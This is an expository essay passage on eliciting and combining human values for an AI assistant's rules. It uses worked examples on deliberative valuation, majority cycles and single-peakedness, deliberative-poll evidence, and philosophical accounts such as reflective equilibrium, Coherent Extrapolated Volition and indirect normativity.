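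An invented example shows how a fair price can differ from the sum of individual answers. A town of 1,000 households has to decide whether to protect a salt marsh, and five residents each represent a fifth of the town. In a survey, they say their households would pay at most £60, £20, £10, £0 and £0 a year, which averages £18 per household, or £18,000 for the town. The five then discuss the marsh for an afternoon, and the organiser asks what every household should pay. They agree on £30, or £30,000 in total.

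If asked again in private what the marsh is worth to their own household, all five could give the same answers as before. The birdwatcher who offered £60 thinks it would be wrong to charge her poorer neighbours that much. One man never visits the marsh and would pay nothing for his own enjoyment, but he thinks the town owes it to its children and will pay £30 if everyone else does. The totals differ by £12,000 because they answered "what is it worth to me?" in the survey and "what should we pay?" when the organiser asked them.

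To find out how much the afternoon itself contributed, the organiser would also have to ask for a fair price before anyone talks. Suppose the five privately name fair prices that average £27. The difference between the two results can then be divided as follows:

30 − 18 = (27 − 18) + (30 − 27) = 9 + 3

The change of question accounts for £9 per household. The remaining £3 came from something that happened during the afternoon, such as new information, a good argument or pressure to agree.

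### Whether groups form values of their own

In *What are shared and social values of ecosystems?*, Kenter, O'Brien and colleagues (2015) criticise how mainstream economics assesses social value. They think groups can form shared values that can't be found by adding up individual answers. They distinguish seven overlapping types of shared value, including the values of a community, values that a group expresses together and values that people form by deliberating.

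In *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making*, Kenter, Jobstvogt, Watson and colleagues (2016) applied this approach to proposed marine protected areas in the UK. They combined deliberative monetary valuation with storytelling and measures of well-being, because they consider prices alone too narrow to convey the shared and cultural values behind them. In the invented town, for example, people might have held a midsummer fair beside the marsh for two centuries. A resident may be unable to say what the fair is worth to her personally, because she values the town keeping it going together.

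Critics can object that such a group has answered a different question rather than formed a new value. *Examining ecosystem services and disservices through deliberative socio-cultural valuation* gives this objection some support. Participants valued a park's benefits and nuisances before and after discussion. Their answers did not differ as long as the same party did the valuing on behalf of the same people, but some answers changed when they had to consider future generations. According to the study, discussions often shift people from valuing for themselves to valuing as or for a group, and researchers rarely say so. But a change of question cannot explain every change in answers, because Dolan's participants changed their private answers to identical questions.

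Conformity is another possible explanation. Some people who agree on a price in front of others may be falsifying their preferences, for example by accepting £30 because they don't want to look mean. Groups also sometimes fail to agree. *Reasoning in the valuation of health-related quality of life* reports that this happened in a pilot study that sought a public value for states of health. The paper suggests allowing more time and bringing in experts in conflict resolution, though with more time people might either persuade each other or wear each other down.

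After the meeting, the organiser could ask each of the five privately what every household should pay. If they all say £30, each now holds the group's view, so individual answers can contain it as long as researchers ask about a fair price after the discussion. If their answers range from £10 to £50, the £30 was a compromise or a result of pressure. In either case, the strong claim that no set of individual answers could contain the shared value looks doubtful. The weaker claim still holds that adding up what people would pay for their own benefit misses this value.

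A defender of shared values could reply that an agreement matters in its own right, as a contract does even if neither party would have chosen its exact terms. This is a good reason for the town to charge £30, but it does not mean that £30 measures what any of the five residents values.

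## Does discussion make people's values easier to combine?

The town with the salt marsh had to charge every household the same price, and an AI assistant that serves many people can face a similar constraint. Developers can let each user decide how formal or talkative the assistant should be. But when the brother wants his drinking kept secret and the sister wants to know about it, one rule has to cover them both. Even with a perfect record of everyone's values, someone would have to combine many answers into one rule, and majority voting can't do that for some sets of answers.

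### Three people, three rules and no winner

Suppose Denise and two others from her jury, the doctor and the engineer, have to choose a rule for the assistant. Under rule A, it tells the sister about the drinking whenever she asks. Under rule B, it tells her only if her brother's life is in immediate danger. Under rule C, it never tells her.

| Person | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Denise | A over B over C | Families need to know |
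| Doctor | B over C over A | Patients who fear exposure stop talking |
| Engineer | C over A over B | Software can't judge danger, so either fixed rule is better than B |

Denise and the engineer prefer A to B. Denise and the doctor prefer B to C. The doctor and the engineer prefer C to A. So every rule loses to another by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, and it arises even though each person's ranking is consistent.

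If the three vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with A against C, B wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. List, Luskin and colleagues describe this problem in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) and note that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that related problems go well beyond majority voting. The political scientist William Riker concluded that these problems undermine the meaningfulness of democracy. Other researchers reply that cycles are rare in practice.

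### Putting the options in a line

The philosopher Christian List points out that the cycle disappears if people's preferences are single-peaked, even if they aren't unanimous. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be lined up so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last.

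The natural line is A, B, C, from most disclosure to least. Denise's and the doctor's rankings fit it, but the engineer ranks B, the middle option, last. Putting A or C in the middle doesn't work either, because the doctor ranks A last and Denise ranks C last.

Now suppose the engineer learns that a trained person would check every alarm before the assistant told anyone. He still wants C most, but he now prefers B to A. Rule B then beats both A and C by two to one, so the cycle is gone, even though the three people still have three different favourites.

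B wins because it is the favourite of the person in the middle of the line. The economist Duncan Black proved that the middle person's favourite wins for any odd number of people with single-peaked preferences. Choosing this option also removes the incentive to lie. Denise can't move the result towards A by exaggerating, because she is already on that side of the middle.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

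*Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (Dryzek and List, 2003) argues that deliberation can promote the conditions under which a group can make a meaningful democratic choice. One of these conditions is single-peakedness. On this view, people who talk may keep different favourites but come to see the choice in the same terms, which List calls meta-agreement.

List and colleagues divide the process into three steps. People first settle on a common dimension, such as the trade-off between cheap and clean energy. They then place the options on it in the same order, for example coal, gas and wind. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by their distance from it. People can also go through these steps alone and happen to arrive at the same dimension. Or they can copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, which would align their preferences just as well.

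List and colleagues tested the hypothesis using nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. Participants ranked three to five options on each issue before and after deliberating. Their measure, S, is the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. In the example, S is 2/3 before the engineer changes his ranking and 1 afterwards. If nobody ranks options as tied, S can't fall below 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four or 2/15 with five, so levels of S are hard to compare between issues with different numbers of options.

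| Prior public attention | Issues | Mean S before | Mean S after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, New Haven tax sharing) | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity supply) | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
| High (New Haven airport, British monarchy, Australian head of state) | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |

Across all 13 issues, S rose by 0.101 on average, so about one more participant in ten fitted the line. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on tax sharing in New Haven, where the options ran in an obvious order from full local control to compulsory sharing. Most or all of that rise came while participants were discussing the issue with each other and with experts, rather than during the weeks of reading beforehand.

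Greater agreement does not explain why discussion made people's rankings easier to combine. List and colleagues also calculated the probability that two random participants have the same favourite. After discussion, it rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.046 on average. This is evidence against simple conformity, since people who copy each other's answers should share favourites more often.

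Rankings moved closer to fitting a single line among participants who knew more at the end. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, S rose by 0.147 among them and by 0.052 among the rest. List and colleagues infer that learning and thinking caused at least part of the change. But the researchers sorted people by how much they knew afterwards, and those who finish well informed may differ in other ways, such as being better at ranking options consistently. On the three issues that had already received a lot of attention, S fell by 0.106 among the less informed. In the Australian and airport cases, this was partly because the best-fitting line changed and many of the less informed still ranked the options along the old one.

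The moderate issues are the most relevant to combining values, because participants ranked broad goals there, such as low cost, a clean environment and new jobs. Two of these polls listed five goals, and even after a weekend of deliberation, no single line fitted more than 36 per cent of participants in one poll and 33 per cent in the other. People's goals seem harder to place on one line than policies that differ by degree.

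Before deliberation, all 13 issues already had an option that no other option could beat, so deliberation wasn't needed to resolve a cycle on any of them. It changed which option that was on eight issues. So although a higher S makes cycles less likely, the main practical effect of deliberation in these polls was to change which option won.

### When people hold on to their own opinions

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to show that when people are strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tends to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them.

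Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis that replicates part of this work, explains the model step by step. Each simulated person has a ranking and a number b, between 0 and 1, for how strongly she favours her own opinion. People announce their rankings one at a time. Each listener then adopts whichever ranking, between her own and the announced one, minimises

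b × (distance from her own)² + (1 − b) × (distance from the announced one)²

One way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of options that they put in a different order.

Suppose the engineer has already changed his ranking to C over B over A, so that B wins. Denise announces A over B over C, and both listeners have a b of 0.8. The doctor disagrees with Denise about two pairs. Keeping her ranking scores 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 and reversing one pair scores 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 1² = 1.0, so she keeps it. The engineer disagrees with Denise about all three pairs. Keeping his ranking scores 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 and reversing one pair scores 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, so he changes it. If he reverses A and B, his ranking returns to C over A over B, and the cycle returns.

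The engineer could instead have reversed B and C, which would have left B the winner, and later announcements might break the cycle. The example only shows how a small concession can create one. The engineer moves towards Denise on one pair of rules without adopting her view of the problem, and his new ranking no longer fits the line that all three had shared. If b had been 0.4, both listeners would have moved further and no cycle would have formed.

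People in the model announce rankings but, unlike jurors, never give reasons, so Sahrani objects that it can't represent meta-agreement. In his own model, people also exchange beliefs about where the options stand on various issues, and discussion can reduce cycles. Both results come from simulations, so they show what could happen under certain assumptions, not how often it happens in practice.

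### How much the first draft matters

Groups often revise a text instead of comparing rankings, as the Vancouver participants did when they edited draft statements together. The 2017 paper *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* models a similar process, where two randomly chosen people at a time bargain over the current outcome and pass the result to the next pair. In some settings, this process provably gets closer to the best outcome for everyone than voting rules that use only people's rankings.

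In *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, Tu and Goel (2026) also assume that the existing draft influences what people are willing to propose. In their example, a professor writes the first draft of a rule for a research lab and pairs of students revise it. Large edits take effort and can seem confrontational, so students propose smaller changes than they want.

Tu and Goel place all possible rules on a line from 0 to 1. If the current draft is at O, and the two people's ideal rules are at U and V, the new draft is

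(1 − λ) × median(U, V, O) + λ × O

where λ is the strength of the draft's pull, from 0 for none to just under 1. Suppose 0 means that the assistant never tells the sister and 1 means that it always does. The draft is at 0.2, and the two people want 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.5, so without any pull they would move the draft to 0.5. With a λ of 0.5, they move it only to 0.35. If one of them wanted 0.1 and the other 0.9, the draft would stay where it was, because any change would make it worse for one of them.

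This pull is a disadvantage early on and an advantage later. Two groups with the same members might start from different drafts, one at 0 and the other at 1. Without any pull, each revision at least halves the expected gap between their drafts, so after ten revisions less than 0.1 per cent of the original gap remains. With a λ of 0.8, between 11 and 35 per cent remains, so the author of the first draft still has a good deal of influence.

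If the revisions continue for long enough, the starting point stops mattering. A stronger pull then keeps the draft steadier and leaves the result no further, on average, from what people want. If people's ideal rules are spread evenly along the line, the average distance between those ideals and the long-run result is about 14 per cent greater than it would be at the best point when the draft has no pull, and less than 2 per cent greater when λ is 0.8. But a jury that meets for four days has time for only a few revisions of each statement, so the early disadvantage of a stronger pull probably matters more there.

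These results are mathematical, and Tu and Goel have not tested them on people. The model assumes that all the rules already lie on one line, so it can't show whether discussion would create that line. It also assumes that people's ideal rules never change, even when a draft stops changing.

### Do people who share reasons also share conclusions?

List and colleagues looked only at how people ranked the options. In *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues also looked at people's reasons. Their deliberative reason index measures whether people agree about what to do as much as they agree about the considerations behind the issue.

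Participants privately sort about 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree" and rank a small set of policies. The researchers calculate two correlations for every pair of participants, one between their views on the statements and one between their rankings of the policies. Each correlation runs from −1 (opposite views) to 1 (identical views). The closer the two correlations are, the more consistent the pair is. A group's index is near 1 if its pairs are highly consistent and near 0 if the pattern looks random.

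Suppose Denise and the doctor have a correlation of 0.7 on considerations but only 0.1 on rules. They care about much the same things but want different rules, which lowers the index. If their correlation on rules rises to 0.7, they are perfectly consistent. But two people who correlate at −0.3 on both are also perfectly consistent, because they disagree about rules as much as they disagree about considerations.

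The most dramatic result among the 19 forums came from a jury of 12 people in Far North Queensland that considered the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest. Before the jury met, its members agreed far more on the considerations than on what to do about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this gap on misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers. The jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. This is the Australian jury that Goodin and Niemeyer studied, so much of the rise may have come before the formal discussion.

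The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and the average participant's score rose by about 0.11. Two control groups answered the questions twice without deliberating, and their indices changed by −0.12 and +0.02, so a change of about 0.1 in one small group could be chance. But if each forum's index had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 16 or more rising would be only about 1 in 450, so the general increase is probably real. It is the effect of the whole process, including the information participants received.

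Niemeyer and colleagues found that group building made the biggest difference, especially when participants worked out their own rules for the discussion. In Uppsala, Sweden, two groups discussed the same topic. The index rose by 0.24 in the group that worked out its own rules and also had mindfulness training, and by 0.19 in the group that was only briefed on how to deliberate. The gap is small and each group had only about 25 people, so most of the evidence for group building comes from comparisons between forums that also differed in topic, country and length.

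A high index does not guarantee that a group can combine its members' values. In the original cycle, the rankings of any two of Denise, the doctor and the engineer have a correlation of −0.5. If each pair's views on the considerations also had a correlation of −0.5, all three pairs would be perfectly consistent and the members would know exactly why they disagreed, but every rule would still lose to another.

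### Pressure can tidy rankings too

The engineer changed his ranking because he learned that a person would check the alarms, and this removed the cycle. But he could have made the same change for other reasons. He might have given up trying to explain that he worried about whether people could rely on the rule, because everyone else talked only about how much the assistant should disclose. Or he might have wanted to stop being the difficult one. In all these cases S rises from 2/3 to 1 and rule B wins, so we can't tell from S why he changed his ranking.

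A simulation in *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference* (2007) shows that conformity alone can make people's rankings easier to combine. Its simulated people followed the majority among others whose rankings were already close to their own, without giving reasons or learning facts. When this circle of others was wide enough, the whole group became much more likely to have a consistent majority ranking, and fewer different rankings survived.

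Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower their index, because people would move towards the same policy without agreeing on the considerations. They add that participants answered in private and so had nothing to gain socially by conforming. But they accept that the index would rise if people conformed on both considerations and policies, and someone who adopts a confident speaker's conclusion may well adopt her arguments too. The best evidence against conformity is that some pairs who still disagreed about both became more consistent, which is hard to explain if everyone was just moving towards the same view.

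A shared line can also leave out something that matters. Sahrani describes an objection by the philosophers Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello, who argue that meta-agreement is more demanding than it looks because the reasons for the two ends of the line have to exclude each other. A person who accepts both reasons may start to judge options by how well they balance the two, which adds another dimension. The engineer's concern about reliability is another dimension too. If the group persuades him that it is unfounded, the new ranking is an improvement. If the group never discusses it, the vote becomes easier because the ranking leaves out his concern.

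A clear winner isn't necessarily the right one, and Condorcet's theorem about when majorities tend to be right assumes that people don't simply copy one another. An organiser can look for copying by giving the same question to several separate groups. If each group's rankings fit along a single line, but the groups settle on different lines or on whichever draft they saw first, much of the order came from the group rather than from the values its members brought. Asking members again in private would also help. If the engineer still minds software deciding what counts as danger and puts B last again, the cycle remains despite the jury's majority for B.

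## Which setting comes closer to what a person really values?

Suppose the organiser asks the engineer again in private, and he does put rule B last. His private ranking now disagrees with his vote in the jury, and a third questionnaire would not settle which of them to record as his values. Researchers can find out which answer lasts longer, which followed more information and which fits better with his other opinions. But they can't use these findings to choose between the answers until they have decided what makes something a person's value. The jury may have improved his answer if a value is whatever survives criticism, but it may have made his answer worse if a value is whatever he wants when nobody is influencing him.

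AI researchers often leave this question open. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorts research on language systems by what the researchers tried to align the systems with, and its most common label is "underspecified". Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, thinks the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values makes it harder to design AIs meant to learn them.

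Philosophers and psychologists have several accounts of what a value is. Most of these accounts give some support, on different grounds, to asking people privately after they have heard other people's reasons. The main exception concerns which rules a group can justify, which may differ from what any of its members values.

### What Denise would want if she knew more

Many philosophers define what is right, or what is good for a person, by what somebody would want or approve of under better conditions. In 1952, Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, is consistent, and has no personal stake or passion that could bias him. On Firth's theory, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. Peter Railton later applied a related idea to an individual's good. On his account, Denise's good is what a fully informed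 version of her, who made no errors in reasoning, would want the actual Denise to want. This can differ from what the informed Denise would want for herself. She would have no use for a leaflet on alcoholism, for example, but she would want the actual Denise to read one.

*Indirect decision theory* writes a similar idea as a formula, in which w is a possible world and U(w) is its value to the person speaking:

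U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection

The judge here is one person, so solitary reflection looks like the natural approximation. An organiser could give Denise a balanced briefing, plenty of time and prompts that expose mistakes in her reasoning, then record what she concludes.

But Firth's observer can do without other people only because he already knows everything they could tell him. Denise does not know what it is like to lose a son to drink, and the bereaved mother could tell her. In New Haven, people learned far more about tax sharing from a morning with neighbours and experts than from weeks of reading. On a full-information account, a person moves closer to her informed wishes when she changes her mind because she has learned something, but may move further from them when she changes it to fit in. Discussion can therefore be the better way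 to reach a judgment that is by definition one person's own, as long as she gives her final answer in private.

Extra time alone may help less than the formula suggests. *The Long (Self-)Correction* rejects the idea that humans' main problem is too little time to think. After another week by herself, Denise may still see every case in light of what happened to her father.

### Can she reach reflective equilibrium by herself?

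The philosopher John Rawls described a method that doesn't require perfect knowledge. A person adjusts her judgments about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* breaks the method into three steps: she looks at her intuitions about some cases, forms a principle that accounts for them, and applies the principle to similar cases. If the principle and her intuitions clash, she revises one or the other.

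Denise might start with the intuition that the assistant should tell the sister, and explain it with the principle that families have a right to know about a relative's illness. She then imagines her own doctor calling her sister about a test result, and realizes she would be furious. She could give up the principle, decide that her fury is unreasonable, or look for a difference between the cases. Perhaps she settles on the principle that relatives should know if they can prevent serious harm. This supports telling the sister about the drinking but keeps Denise's test results private, though she may revise it if another case conflicts with it.

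The essay compares this to a Socratic monologue, so Denise can do it alone. But if she considers only cases that suit her, her principles and judgments will fit together without her having seriously tested them. Philosophers call this result a narrow equilibrium, as opposed to a wide one, which a person reaches after also considering rival principles and the arguments for them. Denise could find rival principles in a book, but confirmation bias makes her likely to skim those chapters, and the doctor in her jury would be harder to ignore.

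*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* makes a similar connection. It supports "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other, because debate allows a comparable style of deliberation. Other people, or possibly AI systems, can therefore help a person reach a wide equilibrium. But only Denise can tell whether her own judgments and principles fit together, and her vote for the jury's compromise doesn't show whether they do.

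Two people can also follow the method carefully and finish with different principles. The essay warns against expecting everyone to converge, and suggests that the people who train AIs use the method to find a more coherent version of their own morality. That would be reasonable for a personal tool such as a diary app, but it is less reassuring for an assistant that answers other people, who may not share its trainers' morality.

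### Agreement that nobody can reach alone

Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a real discussion, where all can speak freely and only the better argument decides. Denise can't complete this test alone. She may be right about what the brother would accept, but he hasn't agreed to it, and he might raise an objection she would never have thought of.

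If Habermas is right, even the most careful solitary reflection can't justify a rule for the assistant. But his test would not reveal what Denise values, because a rule could pass it even if nobody in the discussion would have ranked it first. His view therefore supports using groups to justify rules that people have to share, but gives little reason to think either setting better records one person's values.

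Actual juries also fall well short of the test. In Denise's jury, neither the brother nor the sister was present, three of the twenty members voted against the statement, and the discussion ended because the four days were over. A verdict that members accept because they are tired or do not want to seem difficult does not meet Habermas's conditions.

Robert Goodin's "deliberation within" lies between these positions. A person thinks alone but imagines herself in the position of the others and considers what they would say. Goodin favors it partly because not everyone in a large society can talk with everyone else. Ralston (2010), in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, quotes his argument that the more democratic people's inner reflections become, the less it matters that collective procedures cannot involve everyone as directly as we might like.

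Ralston finds a similar view in the American philosopher John Dewey, who described moral deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing courses of action. Before acting, the person imagines what would follow from each option and how it would look to everyone affected, then chooses. Denise would imagine being the brother when he learns that the assistant has told on him, then being the sister who hears about the drinking from a hospital. Ralston stresses that neither thinker wanted to do away with group discussion.

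The main advantage of a group over deliberation within is that real people can correct Denise when she imagines them wrongly. She might picture a man much like her father, who kept quiet out of pride, when the real man is afraid of losing his children. The jury that Goodin studied with Niemeyer can't show how much this matters, because its members had company even before the formal discussion. A more direct test would be to have people write down what the brother and sister would say, and then compare their answers with what people in those positions actually say. If the answers largely matched, imagination would be an easier substitute for much of the discussion.

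### If there was no answer to find

Dewey also had doubts about asking people at all. Ralston quotes his advice that "if you want to know what a man's values are do not ask him", since people are rarely aware of the values that govern their conduct. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised a different problem, that people may have no settled values to be aware of.

Well-known evidence that people's preferences depend on how they are asked comes from studies of bets. A 90 per cent chance of winning £10 and a 10 per cent chance of winning £90 are both worth £9 on average. Many people choose the likely win over the large prize, but many of the same people put a higher price on the bet with the large prize when asked to price each one. This may be because choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the amount. It therefore makes little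 sense to ask which bet they preferred before they were asked to choose or name a price.

Denise's answers could be like this. The interviewer's question drew her attention to the sister's worry, and the doctor drew it to the patients who stop talking. If she formed each answer from whatever she was attending to at the time, neither the interview nor the jury uncovered a value she already held.

Some answers can still be better than others. An organiser can ask whether Denise had the main considerations in mind when she formed her answer, whether she stands by it after seeing how else she might have answered, and whether she would apply it to the next case. A jury is good at bringing the main considerations to mind, but to tell whether she stands by her answer, she needs a chance to look back at it without the other jurors present.

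de Font-Reaulx (2025) is more optimistic about finding something underneath the answers. He argues that human values have a rational structure that generates new values from existing ones, so an AI could infer some of a person's values from others, as well as from her behaviour. It would do so with a Bayesian Theory of Mind model, which works backwards from what a person does to the beliefs and desires that best explain it. If Denise cares about preventing harm and dislikes gossip, the model might predict that she would want the sister to know about a suicide threat but not about an affair.

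His view and the constructive one conflict less than they seem to. According to Fischhoff and colleagues, people construct their preferences from basic values, and those values could have a stable structure even if nobody has an answer ready about the drinking. In that case the setting would matter more for specific answers like Denise's than for the basic values behind them.

Researchers could test this by asking some people about their values in individual interviews and others after a group discussion, then using each person's answers to predict that person's private decisions about new cases a month later. The setting whose answers predicted better would have come closer to whatever structure exists in people's values. If that were the group setting, however, the discussion might have given people a new structure instead of revealing the old one.

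### If moral questions have right answers

Some philosophers believe there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants or would want. *Alienation and meta-ethics* points out that, on some versions of this view, what a person should do might be wholly alien to her. Denise could know what she values and be wrong about what the assistant should do. So a procedure that is good at finding the right rule may not be good at finding her values. Still, if a right answer exists, people choosing a rule for everybody have a reason to prefer the procedure that finds it most often.

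Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. If every juror has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent, then the majority of a jury with an odd number of members is right more often than a single juror. The majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

Suppose eleven jurors who never meet are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right whenever six or more of them are. There are 462 ways for exactly six of the eleven to be right, and each has a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.00048, so together they contribute 0.22. Adding the probabilities for seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven gives the majority about a 75 per cent chance of being right. With 101 such jurors, the chance is about 98 per cent.

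Discussion may make each juror a better judge, because she learns facts and hears objections. It may also make the jurors copy one another. The table shows the majority's chance of being right in a simple model with eleven jurors. In the model, everybody sometimes follows one speaker, who is right as often as anyone else.

| Each juror is right | Nobody copies | Everyone follows one speaker half the time | Everyone always follows one speaker |
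|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| 65% | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| 70% | 92% | 81% | 70% |

If discussion raises each of the eleven jurors' accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent, but they all follow a single speaker half the time, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time, the same as without discussion. If discussion raises their accuracy to 70 per cent, but they always follow a single speaker, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than without discussion.

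Each juror's own answer improves in the lower rows of the table, even if she copied it. Copying harms only the majority vote, because eleven copied votes carry no more information than one. An organiser who wants good individual answers can therefore tolerate more imitation than one who wants to rely on a majority. Using several separate groups can restore some of the loss. If eleven juries never met, and each followed a speaker who is right 70 per cent of the time, most of the juries would be right 92 per cent of the time.

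Thinking alone doesn't guarantee independence either. The theorem requires that jurors' errors be unrelated, but people who read the same slanted booklet in separate rooms will tend to make the same mistakes, as will people who grew up with the same prejudices. Shared prejudices can also make each person wrong more often than right, and then the theorem implies that a majority does worse than an individual. If each of the eleven is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time. Anyone who believes in moral facts will probably say that large majorities were once wrong about slavery.

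Researchers can check how often people are right about factual questions, but they can't do this for moral questions unless they already know the answers, so nobody can tell which row of the table describes Denise's jury. The theorem is a good reason to gather judgments from people who have not influenced one another, but a much weaker reason to trust the majority's view on confidentiality.

### Growing up together, or thinking alone for centuries

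Two proposals for guiding a very powerful AI give opposite answers on whether to determine people's values individually or together. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, since he would choose that box if he knew the facts. He proposes that the AI work out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together", then act on the parts that cohere.

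The last condition rules out solitary reflection. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to model who someone would become by deciding everything "alone in a padded cell". People predictably influence each other, so a model without this influence would be inaccurate. He also thinks that some social forces make people nicer, and wants the model to include them. It could leave out others, such as his example of a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The AI would then have to separate good influences from bad, as the organisers of a jury do, but on a far larger scale.

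Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong when an AI extrapolates what someone would want, though he calls the categories ad hoc:

- Spread means that the result is unpredictable. Denise might end up for or against telling the sister depending on whom she happened to sit beside.
- Muddle means that a person's wishes contradict each other. Denise would be angry with an assistant that told, and equally angry with one that kept quiet.
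- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Denise accepted the doctor's point within minutes, which makes it a short distance. A conclusion that she could not understand even after it had been explained would be a long one.

Agreement between people's volitions depends on how strong and clear they are as well as how many people share them, so it differs from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the result is too chaotic, he wants the AI to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

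He is much more cautious about people doing this for each other. A helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and should accept Fred's answer if he still disagrees after hearing the argument. The same rule would suit an organiser, who can explain the jury's reasoning to Denise but should not record its conclusion as hers if she rejects it.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) instead relies on a single person's reflection. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the proposal, it specifies a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the brain finally produces, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how good it is. Nobody could carry out the calculation, but it would still have a definite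 result, just as there is a definite number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The hope is that an AI could at least approximate that result.

Using only one person avoids conformity and the need to combine conflicting rankings, but the result depends heavily on whose brain it is. An isolated mind could also go badly wrong over several centuries with no one to notice, though with a powerful enough computer it might simulate people to argue with. Christiano claims that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he does not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

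A commenter in an online discussion called *CEV* also doubts that growing up together would produce the harmony Yudkowsky hopes for. The commenter argues that people differ widely in who they wish they were, and that the clause about growing up together merely obscures how hard it would be to reconcile those differences. The commenter would prefer to find out what humanity agrees on now and extrapolate from that. This would keep the result closer to people's present values, including their present mistakes.

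### Reflection can end in different places

Both proposals assume that reflection leads to a particular set of values. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that different procedures may lead to different values, and that there may be nothing independent of our own attitudes that determines which procedure has authority. The same difficulty arises with Yudkowsky's Fred. Yudkowsky expects that if someone educated Fred for years until he could write the code for an AI himself, small differences in that education would probably lead him to write a different AI.

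The problem applies to Denise as well. Suppose she spends a year on the question and hears the bereaved mother first. She may come to see secrecy as the danger and treat the doctor's warning as a complication. If she hears the doctor first, she may instead build her view around trust and treat the mother's story as a tragic exception. Either way, she ends up with the same information and makes no mistake in logic, yet each version of her would think the other had missed the point. So defining her value as what she would conclude after careful reflection isn't enough to pick out an answer.

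If Denise reflects on which procedure is best, she has to do that in some particular way too, alone or in company, starting with one consideration or another. Each way might lead her to favor that same way. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose how to reflect, and that this choice is partly subjective.

How much this matters depends on how often reasonable procedures disagree, and there is little evidence on that. The New Haven poll offers some, since groups that discussed tax sharing first ended with almost the same average opinion as groups that discussed it second. However, all the groups had the same briefing and met on the same weekend, and similar averages can hide individual opinions that moved in opposite directions.

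A better test would randomly assign people to reflect alone and then talk in a group, to do the reverse, or to do only one of the two. Each condition would take the same total time, and the order of the arguments would vary between people. Answers that stay the same across conditions are the best candidates for what people really value. Perhaps nearly everyone would conclude that the assistant should not tell the brother's secret to someone who asks casually, while their views on how much danger justifies telling the sister would depend on the procedure. A developer could then rely on the first result but would have no basis for claiming that the public has a settled view on the second.

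### Which procedures Americans say they would accept

If the choice of procedure is partly subjective, it makes sense to ask people which procedures they would accept. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed a non-representative sample of about 1,000 workers in the United States. Respondents disagreed strongly on issues such as abortion, and many said their view would not change even if they changed their beliefs about relevant facts, such as whether the foetus was conscious. If they are right, better information would change fewer moral judgments than the full-information accounts suggest. But people may be bad at predicting this, since participants in deliberations often change their answers after learning new facts.

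The survey then asked respondents how far they agreed with seven accounts of where good social policy comes from: a representative body, a team of leading experts, a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, very long thought, whatever most people consent to, whatever makes people happiest, and whatever the respondent's friends and family agree with. On average, respondents leaned towards agreement with all seven. They most often chose democracy as their favourite and liked deferring to friends and family least. Agreement rose when they imagined a future society whose members were wise, well informed and well-meaning. It fell when the procedure reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, but on average they still leaned towards agreement with every procedure except deferring to friends and family.

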